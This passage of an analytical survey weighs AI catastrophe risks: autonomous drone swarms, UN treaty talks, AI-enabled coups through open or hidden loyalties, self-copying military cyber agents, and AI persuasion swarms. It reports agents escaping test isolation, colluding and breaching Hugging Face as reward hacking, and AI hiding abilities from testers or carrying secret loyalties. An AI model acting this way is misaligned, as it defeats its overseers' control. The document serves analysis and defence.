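The comparison between battle and massacre is convincing, and it makes the slow progress of military autonomy less reassuring. Choussat's view that little work remains is less secure. He says that the parts exist and mostly need to be combined in a small, efficient machine, but that kind of task can take engineers years, and he cites no test of a complete weapon. In 2020, three years after *Slaughterbots*, the commenter on the Institute's post thought it telling that nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public. Choussat thinks most countries have no motive to develop them, since a weapon that cannot tell friend from enemy is of little use to an army. If he is right, the absence of these weapons reflects governments' lack of interest more than the limits of engineering.

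Choussat expects the United States and China to be the first countries able to build fully autonomous drones, but to gain little from them because both already have nuclear weapons. He thinks the drones would appeal most to rogue states that want to threaten a stronger enemy and have no nuclear weapons.

Choussat thinks chemical and biological weapons would be poor deterrents for such a state. Chemical weapons are difficult to spread over a whole city, so they cause extreme fear but limited destruction, and using them risks massive retaliation. Biological weapons may spread back to the country that released them, and they act too slowly and invisibly to pose an immediate threat. He argues that a large drone force could besiege one city immediately and stay within it. The state could build that force from ordinary commercial parts, which sanctions have failed to keep out of Russia, or get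 designs from Russia or China. Choussat also fears that some governments would supply terrorist groups with drones.

Kallenborn came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that drone swarms would make a poor strategic deterrent. They disagree partly because Kallenborn compares swarms with nuclear weapons, while Choussat compares them with the alternatives to nuclear weapons. But Kallenborn's reason also applies to rogue states. Drones face many kinds of defence, and a threat deters only if the enemy believes the attack would get through. A state could stage a demonstration to convince its enemy, but that would also show the enemy what to prepare for.

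Choussat's own objection to chemical weapons also seems to apply to drones. Machines that hunt civilians would cause extreme fear, and they might provoke unlimited retaliation even if moderately effective defences limited the destruction. His case that these weapons will be easy to build is therefore stronger than his case that rogue states would be wise to build them. However, governments sometimes buy weapons that serve them badly, and someone else could still acquire a stockpile built for deterrence.

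### The treaty talks

In 2020 the Future of Life Institute proposed an international agreement that would ban small anti-personnel weapons first and leave defensive systems mostly alone. It argued that major powers would give up little of military value. A large majority of states now want negotiations. In November 2024 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* by Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups. The alliance reported a vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, a year later in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and 163 votes in favour in October 2026 in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

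The detailed talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a group of experts from the member states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons on 5 September 2026. This makes at least partly outdated Choussat's complaint in July that the UN had not settled basic questions such as the definition of autonomy. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, also named India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations.

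The member states then met from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, which Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. The talks ran overnight and ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

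The experts have those two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" because a binding protocol remains possible, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had merely agreed to keep talking. Both descriptions are fair, since governments have moved from discussing the subject to drafting a text, but none has promised to be bound by it.

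Russia did most to obstruct stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules either, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which relays reporting by The Guardian. Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one. Because Ukraine relies so heavily on drones, its position lends some support to the Institute's view that armies could accept limits without giving up the drones they need most.

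The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in the 1990s, but it would not bind countries that refused to join. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing such a ban because, as Kallenborn points out, full autonomy exists mainly in computer code. Two drones may look identical even if only one can select and attack people on its own, and a software update could give the other the same ability.

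## The view that loyal machine forces would let a few people seize power

When a government buys combat robots for its own army, the danger is that they will do exactly what it orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers to carry weapons, officials to apply laws and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. If machines did all this work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's consent.

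On this view, a coup would therefore require neither hacking nor a malfunction, because the chain of command already carries one person's orders to a whole force. Better engineering would not remove the danger, because a coup leader wants robots that reliably do what their owner intends. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of a podcast on AI risk, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that safety researchers hope to achieve this same reliability, which they call alignment. Davidson replied that a coup could happen even if they failed, because a president who wrongly believed that his robots were loyal could still use them to seize power, though he might later lose it to them.

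The report is about AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025. Such AI would surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking, and would control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Since then, software has come closer to this description than robots have.

### What refusal has prevented

In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal not to obey them. Many conscripts heard it on transistor radios, and enough of them refused to cooperate that the putsch collapsed within days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners confined President Gorbachev to his holiday home and planned to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to carry out the assault, and the coup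 failed on its third day.

Some people in both cases did not refuse, including some elite troops in Algiers who followed the generals. Refusal worked partly because the plotters could not know in advance which units would obey. A general with a robot battalion could learn whether it would obey by testing one robot.

Officials can also refuse orders. Forethought gives the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. A third official dismissed the prosecutor, but the resignations alerted the public. An AI system in the same post would raise no alarm unless someone had designed it to.

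However, human refusal is far from reliable protection. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each, enough soldiers went along. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. These countries would lose the most if machines replaced soldiers.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

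Of the three developments that Forethought says would make coups easier, AI systems' open loyalty to an institution's leader requires the least technical ingenuity. In one of the report's scenarios, an army buys robots during a crisis with a rival power, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority, so the robots would obey some illegal orders. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Replacing those operators would remove this check unless someone builds a substitute.

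Davidson told AXRP that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he was not confident that its text would forbid one. Even a robot that put the law first would have to judge whether an order was legal, often with little knowledge of the situation. A commander could give it false information, or use an AI adviser to search for a legal pretext that no human officer would take seriously. This worry is persuasive because a pretext that works on one robot should work on every robot with the same software, whereas a general has to persuade human officers one by one.

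AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone else while appearing to serve the army. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to arrange this. AI systems increasingly help build their successors, so one generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. Researchers have already trained models to conceal a goal, although in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover.

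Davidson himself gave several reasons on AXRP why a company might not dare to give its AI a hidden loyalty. Years later, someone could use a better test to detect the loyalty in a stored copy of the model. Training records or employees could also reveal the plan. An army would use hundreds of specialised systems, and the contractors who build them would check the designs. Filan added that a company able to create an AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI had hidden goals of its own. Davidson thought the company's private tests might settle that doubt, but he agreed that a firm worried about misalignment would hesitate to put its AI in charge of weapons. A president faces fewer of these obstacles because he can demand loyalty openly and claim that it is legitimate.

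The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. When Forethought published its report, the cost of developing the most advanced models was rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which favours a few rich companies. But the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three a year, so smaller groups could often catch up within a year or two. Forethought expects AI that does AI research to widen the gap. It cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated research would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If progress sped up less, rivals would probably remain close enough to check one another.

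*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 post by a first-time contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The post argues that Mythos makes some routes to a coup more plausible because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. Disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, however, and a language model cannot physically guard government buildings. Still, Anthropic's decision fits Forethought's prediction that companies would withhold their most dangerous capabilities. Withholding those capabilities leaves them in fewer hands, even when the motive is safety.

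### Routes to power

The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes between a military coup, a private group building its own force, and elected leaders gradually dismantling democracy. Each risk factor would work differently in each case.

| | Military coup | Privately built force | Erosion of a democracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open loyalty | The army's robots obey a president or general even when the order is illegal | A company's AI workers and robots obey its chief executive, so nobody reports a weapons project | AI officials carry out surveillance and censorship that human officials might refuse |
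| Hidden loyalty | Robots that passed the army's tests obey an outsider | The company's AI understates its abilities when outsiders test it | AI advisers mislead the leader's opponents |
| Exclusive access | Plotters take over or disable military systems that others command | The company designs weapons faster than the government can respond | The leader has better propaganda, strategy and legal advice than the opposition |

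The private force is the hardest of these to believe in, because its builders would have to keep it secret. Forethought argues that AI could do both the design and the manufacturing, so no workers could reveal the secret. But the factories would still need land, electricity and raw materials, and suppliers and neighbours would notice them. Forethought considers it more plausible that a company would build a large civilian industry openly and convert it to weapons production when the government tried to break it up. Antitrust cases often take years, which would give the company time to make the switch.

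Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. He thinks this is partly because soldiers operate the weapons and partly because armies buy from several companies. Autonomous weapons would not need soldiers to operate them, and if a single AI company dominated, armies would no longer have several suppliers. A closer precedent is the 2023 march towards Moscow by Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries, which he called off.

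A democracy can erode without robots. Davidson points to Venezuela, a democracy for decades before its leaders gradually removed the limits on their power, and to Hungary as a more recent example of checks and balances disappearing. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full, and cheap AI labour would let a leader do so. A state that drew its revenue from taxing AI companies might also care less about its citizens' prosperity, as has happened in some countries rich in oil or minerals.

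Some evidence suggests that this route is already open. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that the features that assist authoritarian rule also occur in democracies. These features include gaps in oversight and the merging of large personal datasets, and they do not depend on particularly advanced or accurate AI. This weakens Forethought's assumption that AI must become far more capable before it adds much to the danger, at least for the slow dismantling of democracy. However, a system that helps a government watch people is far less powerful than one that lets a leader dismiss the legislature.

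### How many machines a coup needs

A coup might not require armies to hand over most of their work to machines, which some military sociologists doubt they will do. Forethought lists coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and only 10 took part in Ghana in 1981.

Davidson explains such cases with an idea from political scientist Naunihal Singh. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own countrymen and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing their victory. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers can fall in line and the coup can succeed. Davidson concludes that plotters could need the loyalty of only 10% of a machine force, provided that the other 90% did nothing.

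The African examples show that small forces have been enough in states with small armies and weak institutions, but this is only limited evidence about the United States. Singh's explanation also depends on human psychology. A robot does not fear ending up on the losing side, and a radio announcement would not sway one programmed to defend the legislature. Loyal human troops might be more willing to fire on robots than on fellow soldiers. Automation could therefore make a bluff less likely to succeed.

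Much would depend on how the designers prepared the uncommitted machines for a crisis. Making them stand still whenever their orders conflict would give the plotters the passive majority they need, even though it seems cautious.

### Holding power afterwards

Machines need power, repairs, spare parts and ammunition. Forethought responds to this problem mainly by assuming that AI will learn to do physical work too. It cites Benjamin Todd's rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers. It accepts that robots would first have to improve significantly. Their limited ability is a bigger obstacle today than their price, because humanoids are still on trial in factories and would be poor mechanics.

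Until robots can repair one another, a machine army will depend on human technicians, who could go on strike. This is a weaker check than soldiers' refusal to shoot, because plotters can seize a capital in a day, long before most machines need repair. Plotters would also have fewer technicians than soldiers to pay or threaten, and repairing a drone troubles the conscience less than firing into a crowd. The need for maintenance mainly limits how long machines alone could hold a country.

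The new rulers would also need a working economy. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that returned the country to more democratic rule because of widespread discontent. He thinks powerful AI could replace the people who withheld their cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which draws on work by Davidson and his coauthors, adds that a loyal robot police force could suppress uprisings. Both claims are plausible for the AI that Forethought imagines, but running an economy without its workers is a far larger task than automating a few battalions.

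A rival service might intervene before the new rulers were secure. Forethought replies that in past coups other units often stood aside out of fear, confusion or inertia, and that plotters might disable machines they could not command. Foreign governments can also intervene. The coup in Gabon failed because French paratroopers restored the president within days. Few governments would risk intervening against a nuclear power, and Forethought worries more that whoever seized the leading AI country could then dominate the others.

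When AXRP's host asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10%, called the number "very made up", and gave no time period. He suggested two uncertain steps with a chance of about 40% each, which would give 16%, not 10%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since a president and a company could each attempt a coup. The estimate shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it is too rough to support much else. He regards China and Russia as more exposed because their leaders start with fewer limits on their power.

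### Safeguards

Forethought wants governments to ensure that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and to buy such systems from several independent suppliers. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, from the US National Defense University, also advises against concentrating authority at a single point. It recommends building legal and ethical limits into software and command procedures instead of relying on occasional outside reviews.

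Davidson suggests that one company's AI could operate each robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. A hidden loyalty in one system would then not be enough to control the robot. But anyone who controlled the shutdown system could disable the units loyal to the government while a few others seized the capital, so the power to shut robots down would need to be divided as carefully as the power to command them.

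Proposals for AI companies include independent audits for hidden loyalties, security measures that even senior executives cannot bypass, and wider access to powerful models. Davidson said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that AI systems should follow the law and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. This would restore something like the check that officials provide when they refuse orders and speak out.

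The law is often unclear, though, and somebody must decide how the machines will interpret it. If the machines follow the intentions of the people who wrote their instructions, those people gain too much power. If they defer to a court or committee, its members could stage the coup. If they follow the bare text, a clever leader can look for loopholes. Forethought finds no complete solution and recommends testing the systems on as many difficult cases as possible, including absurd ones.

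Filan raised the opposite danger, that machines might enforce the law too well. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson conceded that he had not thought enough about this. He said that once a government automates its army, the software will determine how the army responds if California tries to secede, even if no one chose that response deliberately.

Safeguards against coups could also affect the chance that AI itself takes over. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* noted that more audits would help against both dangers, while other measures might make an AI takeover more likely. Anyone who thinks rule by AI would be much worse than rule by a human dictator therefore has reason to assess each measure separately.

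Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before attempting a coup. It hopes that some would survive because no one person could abolish them, and that leaders who never see an easy opportunity might never consider a coup. That hope is reasonable in a country where courts, legislators and companies still have independent power. An autocrat would have to accept limits on himself, and Davidson said that the problem in autocracies sometimes feels hopeless to him. Democracies could refuse to sell autocrats their most powerful AI, but he expects that this would only delay them until China developed its own and sold it to them.

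## The view that large numbers of software agents are the nearer danger

Unlike a robot army, software doesn't need fuel, ammunition or repairs, and anyone with enough computers can turn one copy of a program into a thousand. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University argue that military AI cyber agents, which would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction, are therefore a credible path to catastrophe that most writers on military AI have overlooked. They compare a robot that escapes control to an industrial accident, since it stops when its supplies run out. An agent that had copied itself across the internet might keep attacking power, fuel and water systems for much longer.

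Dubber and Lazar follow the legal scholar Richard Posner in defining a catastrophe as an event of low or unknown probability that would inflict enormous losses. Posner puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale, and pandemics and large asteroid strikes higher up. The tsunami killed more than 200,000 people but did not disturb the global order, so an agent could cause a catastrophe in this sense without causing anything close to global collapse.

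They worry most about states losing control of their agents, which would be an accident rather than misuse. But an agent could do the same damage on its owner's orders, and most of their argument applies to both cases.

### From single tasks to a whole operation

Dubber and Lazar divide a cyberattack into seven stages, following a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The stages run from collecting information about a target to achieving the attacker's final purpose. For each stage they cite research prototypes or reports of state hackers using AI, and conclude that the main task left is to join the parts. They consider the final stage the weakest, because the agent must decide for itself what to do in a messy, unfamiliar network. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

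Joining the parts may be harder than they suggest, because errors accumulate. An agent that succeeds at each of the seven stages 90% of the time would complete only 48% of its operations (0.9⁷). At 80% per stage, the figure falls to 21%. In several of their examples, people asked a chatbot for help and then used the answer themselves, so a human could catch the mistakes.

A low success rate matters much less to someone who can run many agents. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and a failed attack may alert other defenders. Even so, someone running many agents could tolerate a failure rate that no team of human hackers could sustain.

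Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, have studied a similar system, which they call a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent. To qualify, it would have to run an entire operation that now takes a team of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. In Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, they argue that a shortage of skilled people often limits attackers. They cite Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyberattacks became cruder within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine. With enough agents, an attacker could attack all the companies in an industry at the same time.

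The Institute's researchers think that such agents could be feasible before the end of the decade. Part of their evidence comes from the security firm Irregular, which found that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. This progress is very fast, but these challenges have a clear goal and a solution that the testers know exists, unlike a campaign lasting months. That is probably why the researchers want governments to test models on realistic, multi-stage attacks.

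### Why states might build them

Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would want such agents. A government that can threaten another country's electricity and water has a powerful means of coercion. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the network. They think this would appeal to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons, and they expect competition to push governments into fielding agents before testing them properly.

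Dubber and Lazar themselves raise a problem for the dead hand when they discuss arms control. A cyber weapon loses its value once the enemy learns which flaw it exploits, so a state can hardly prove that its threat is real without weakening it. An agent that could find new flaws would partly solve this, because its owner could demonstrate it on one target without revealing how it would attack the next. The enemy would still have to believe that the agent would succeed again.

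There is better evidence that governments want cyber agents for ordinary competition. In March 2026 the White House published a strategy that promised to promote AI agents for network defence and disruption. A later article in Just Security interprets a US government memo as leaving room for private companies to run AI cyber operations on the government's behalf. Dubber and Lazar warn against giving these tools to outside groups, which may lack the discipline and safeguards to control them. The United States may also have little or no lead to protect. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by most assessments China will have comparable models within a year, if it does not have them already.

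A government that wants agents may not want them to run unsupervised. States have mostly kept their cyberattacks below the level that would provoke a war, partly because human operators could pause or abort them. The Institute's researchers fear that an agent might spread into a rival's military networks, or that the rival might mistake an intrusion for an attack on its nuclear command system. Either could start a nuclear crisis before anyone had time to explain. The researchers think this is unlikely, but it is a more believable threat to the global order than a long blackout, because most of the harm would come from how governments reacted. The players in RAND's exercise reacted similarly when they suspected China.

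### Whether anyone could shut them down

Dubber and Lazar's case depends most on how hard such agents would be to contain. They imagine an agent that copies itself, spreads parts of its model across computers in different countries and keeps duplicates of each part. If defenders removed some of the computers, the rest could replace what was missing, so defenders would have to find every fragment. Dubber and Lazar think complete removal could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

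They accept that a model scattered in this way would be slow and would depend on unreliable connections, but call these engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. They underrate how much hardware a capable model needs. Dubber and Lazar themselves expect an agent to install full copies only where it finds enough computing power, such as idle clusters of AI chips. Such clusters are far scarcer than the "billions of potentially vulnerable devices" they mention elsewhere, and their owners have a reason to notice unexplained use because they pay for the electricity. The Institute's researchers also treat computing power as something a runaway agent would have to acquire, and name cloud companies among the likely targets. Software agents therefore have supply lines too, and defenders could watch the data centres. Monitoring would become much harder if capable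 models could run on ordinary computers.

Dubber and Lazar also answer a possible objection that copying such large files would give the agent away. They cite four thefts, including the breach of the American health insurer Anthem, in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without timely detection. Their reply is convincing about copying but less so about running the model afterwards, because a working model, unlike a stolen file sitting unnoticed on a disk, uses a great deal of processing power for as long as it runs.

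People who hold this view answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile by pointing to two computer worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 even though neither could adapt to what it encountered. The worms are strong evidence that malicious software can spread around the world without being intelligent. But governments and world trade carried on, which suggests that the damage would have to be much greater to amount to a catastrophe.

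### Infrastructure that works without computers

Dubber and Lazar do not expect a treaty to prevent any of this, because inspectors could not easily verify a ban and code spreads more easily than nuclear material. When a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, criminals soon had them too. Dubber and Lazar want governments to avoid such leaks, and researchers to think carefully before releasing models that can carry out attacks. They also recommend research into software that spots unusual behaviour on a network, decoy systems that lure agents, and ways to damage a hostile model once defenders have found it.

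Their most practical advice is to limit the harm an intruder can do. Operators should separate their networks so that someone who breaks into a water plant's systems cannot reach the power grid. Staff should be able to run essential equipment by hand. Governments and companies should keep some records on paper, maintain manual signalling and have recovery plans that do not depend on the affected network.

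These measures would help just as much against human hackers or a botched update, so their value does not depend on how likely the worst scenario is. Dubber and Lazar concede that security experts have recommended many of them for years and that operators have often neglected them because of the cost. Manual control also requires people who know how to use it, and RAND warned in its ports scenario that a country that relied on machines might no longer have enough such people.

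The Institute's researchers expect organisations with little money to have the most difficulty, such as regional utilities, hospitals and the small teams that maintain free software. They give the example of cURL, a widely used tool whose maintainers stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving many poor reports written with AI. cURL lost one of its defences this way even though nobody had attacked it.

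### What agents have done so far

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty targets. The attackers automated 80 to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security, which describes the operation as the first known large cyber campaign that an AI system mostly planned and executed. The campaign is better evidence of feasibility than the separate prototypes Dubber and Lazar had to rely on.

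The percentage comes from Anthropic's own assessment, and it does not measure how important the remaining human work was. If people chose the targets and corrected the agent at critical moments, the last 10% may have mattered more than the rest. The purpose was espionage, so the campaign is not evidence that agents can damage a power station. The attackers also relied on a commercial service whose owner could detect them and cut them off. They would have avoided that weakness by running a model on their own computers.

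In July 2026 agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that models in its internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised board and 700 of them worked together on the attack. The article, which draws on reports by OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research, describes the operation as reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the testers did not intend.

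Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

This was a true swarm. It is the best evidence so far that hundreds of agents can organise an attack without human direction, and that a leading AI company can take days to notice. A malicious operator could have started the attack more easily, by ordering it.

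The incident supports the rest of Dubber and Lazar's argument much less. There were 1,200 agents because OpenAI was running that many in its tests, so the number is not evidence that an agent can multiply on its own or survive attempts to remove it. The models were also working under reduced safeguards. As in the espionage campaign, all the reported harm was to computer systems and code.

To cause physical damage, an agent would also have to get from an office network into a plant's controls, understand equipment that differs from site to site, and defeat safety devices that may not be connected to any network. It could threaten a whole country only by doing this at many sites before engineers could switch to manual control. Agents might cause physical damage more easily by hijacking robots, if those robots were capable of serious harm.

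### Persuasion by many agents

Software agents could also do political harm without breaking into computer systems. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep the same identities over time and work towards a shared goal. The accounts would adjust their messages to people's reactions with very little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting similar text at similar times. A swarm could vary its language and timing so that thousands of accounts looked like unconnected citizens.

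The main danger is a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is often sensible if those others have made up their own minds. If one operator controls a thousand agents, their agreement is no more informative than one agent's opinion, but readers may treat it as the agreement of a thousand independent people. The number of agents therefore matters even if no single message is especially persuasive.

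Schroeder and colleagues describe other harms. Swarms could harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or fill the web with falsehoods that later AI models absorb during training. They could also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until voters accepted a postponed election. That last case comes closest to a breakdown of order, but it would happen slowly and in one country at a time. The researchers present all these outcomes as conditional, since much depends on whether social media companies keep rewarding attention over authenticity.

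Researchers can more easily measure how well an AI system persuades one person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The table gives the human persuaders' effect in points, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how many points larger the AI's effect was.

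| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and they stood to win up to £1,000. For the coached round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI, but their own performance improved too little to distinguish from chance.

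The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. An operator who did not care about accuracy would therefore lose little persuasive power by letting the AI make things up.

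In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI's advantage extended from changing opinions to raising real money, although the sums were very small.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. By then the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

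### From experiments to elections

None of these experiments measured votes, so a one-point shift on an agreement scale can't be read as a one-point shift in an election. The researchers paid the participants, who typically spent 14 minutes in a conversation about policy. A political operator would first have to persuade strangers to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is, and that friends may be harder to out-persuade than the strangers in their study. Rapid fading would be less of a problem for an operator who held the conversations in the last week of a campaign. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

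In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed people to run fake accounts, tried to influence American politics on Twitter. This is the best-documented real case that Schroeder and colleagues discuss, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. 1% of users saw 70% of what the agency posted. They point out that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which measures of opinion and turnout do not fully capture. They argue that the cost and slowness of human labour limited the operation, and that AI could remove those limits.

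That argument is convincing about cost but less so about audience. Cheap agents can write far more posts, but other users still have to see them. A swarm whose agents joined online communities and behaved like ordinary members might find a wider audience, though Schroeder and colleagues cite no election in which one has done so. They mention AI-made material in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, which is evidence that it was used but not that it affected the results.

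Their proposed defences focus on how accounts behave, so that nobody has to decide which political claims are true. Platforms would continuously look for signs of hidden coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Stronger identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, but they could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, so the researchers suggest letting people verify themselves and still post anonymously. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that platforms could also limit how much and how quickly an account can write. That might remove much of a single agent's advantage over a skilled human, but an operator could open more accounts to compensate.

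## The view that the danger is overstated

Defences cost money and often restrict people who have done nothing wrong, so it matters whether the danger is as great as people claim. Some sceptics say that machines could not cause catastrophic harm, or almost certainly won't. Others accept that they could, but think that other dangers or remedies deserve more attention. A government could ignore the problem only if it accepted the first view.

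Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, belongs to the second group. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he wants writers to reserve the word "existential" for threats to humanity's survival. He calls looser use a form of "threat inflation", meaning more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, and says it can draw money away from more serious problems. The complaint is fair to some of this debate. RAND's table, for example, lists several mass-casualty events as catastrophic, though changing the label would not make those events less likely.

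### Drones in real wars

Anthony King's *Robot Wars* (2024), a paper from the University of Exeter, argues that scholars debating autonomous weapons overestimate what autonomous drone swarms can do, underestimate how much the swarms depend on other weapons, and wrongly presume that autonomy will favour the attacker.

King argues more broadly in his book *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that AI will not replace human commanders and combatants. He objects to treating simulations as if they were battles. In a 2020 trial, an AI pilot beat a human 5–0 in simulated air combat, but the AI knew exactly where its opponent was at all times, and the human was used to training rules that forbid head-on shots. A real pilot also has to deal with weather, breakdowns and changes of mission.

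The war in Ukraine partly supports King on swarms. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), Robert Tollast, a researcher at the British defence institute, writes that nobody has used swarms there on any meaningful scale. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, calls them a battlefield staple and mentions a unit that had used one company's swarm software more than 100 times. The two accounts can both be right, because the swarms in use are real but much too small for mass killing. A human chooses the target, and the drones then decide among themselves which attacks first.

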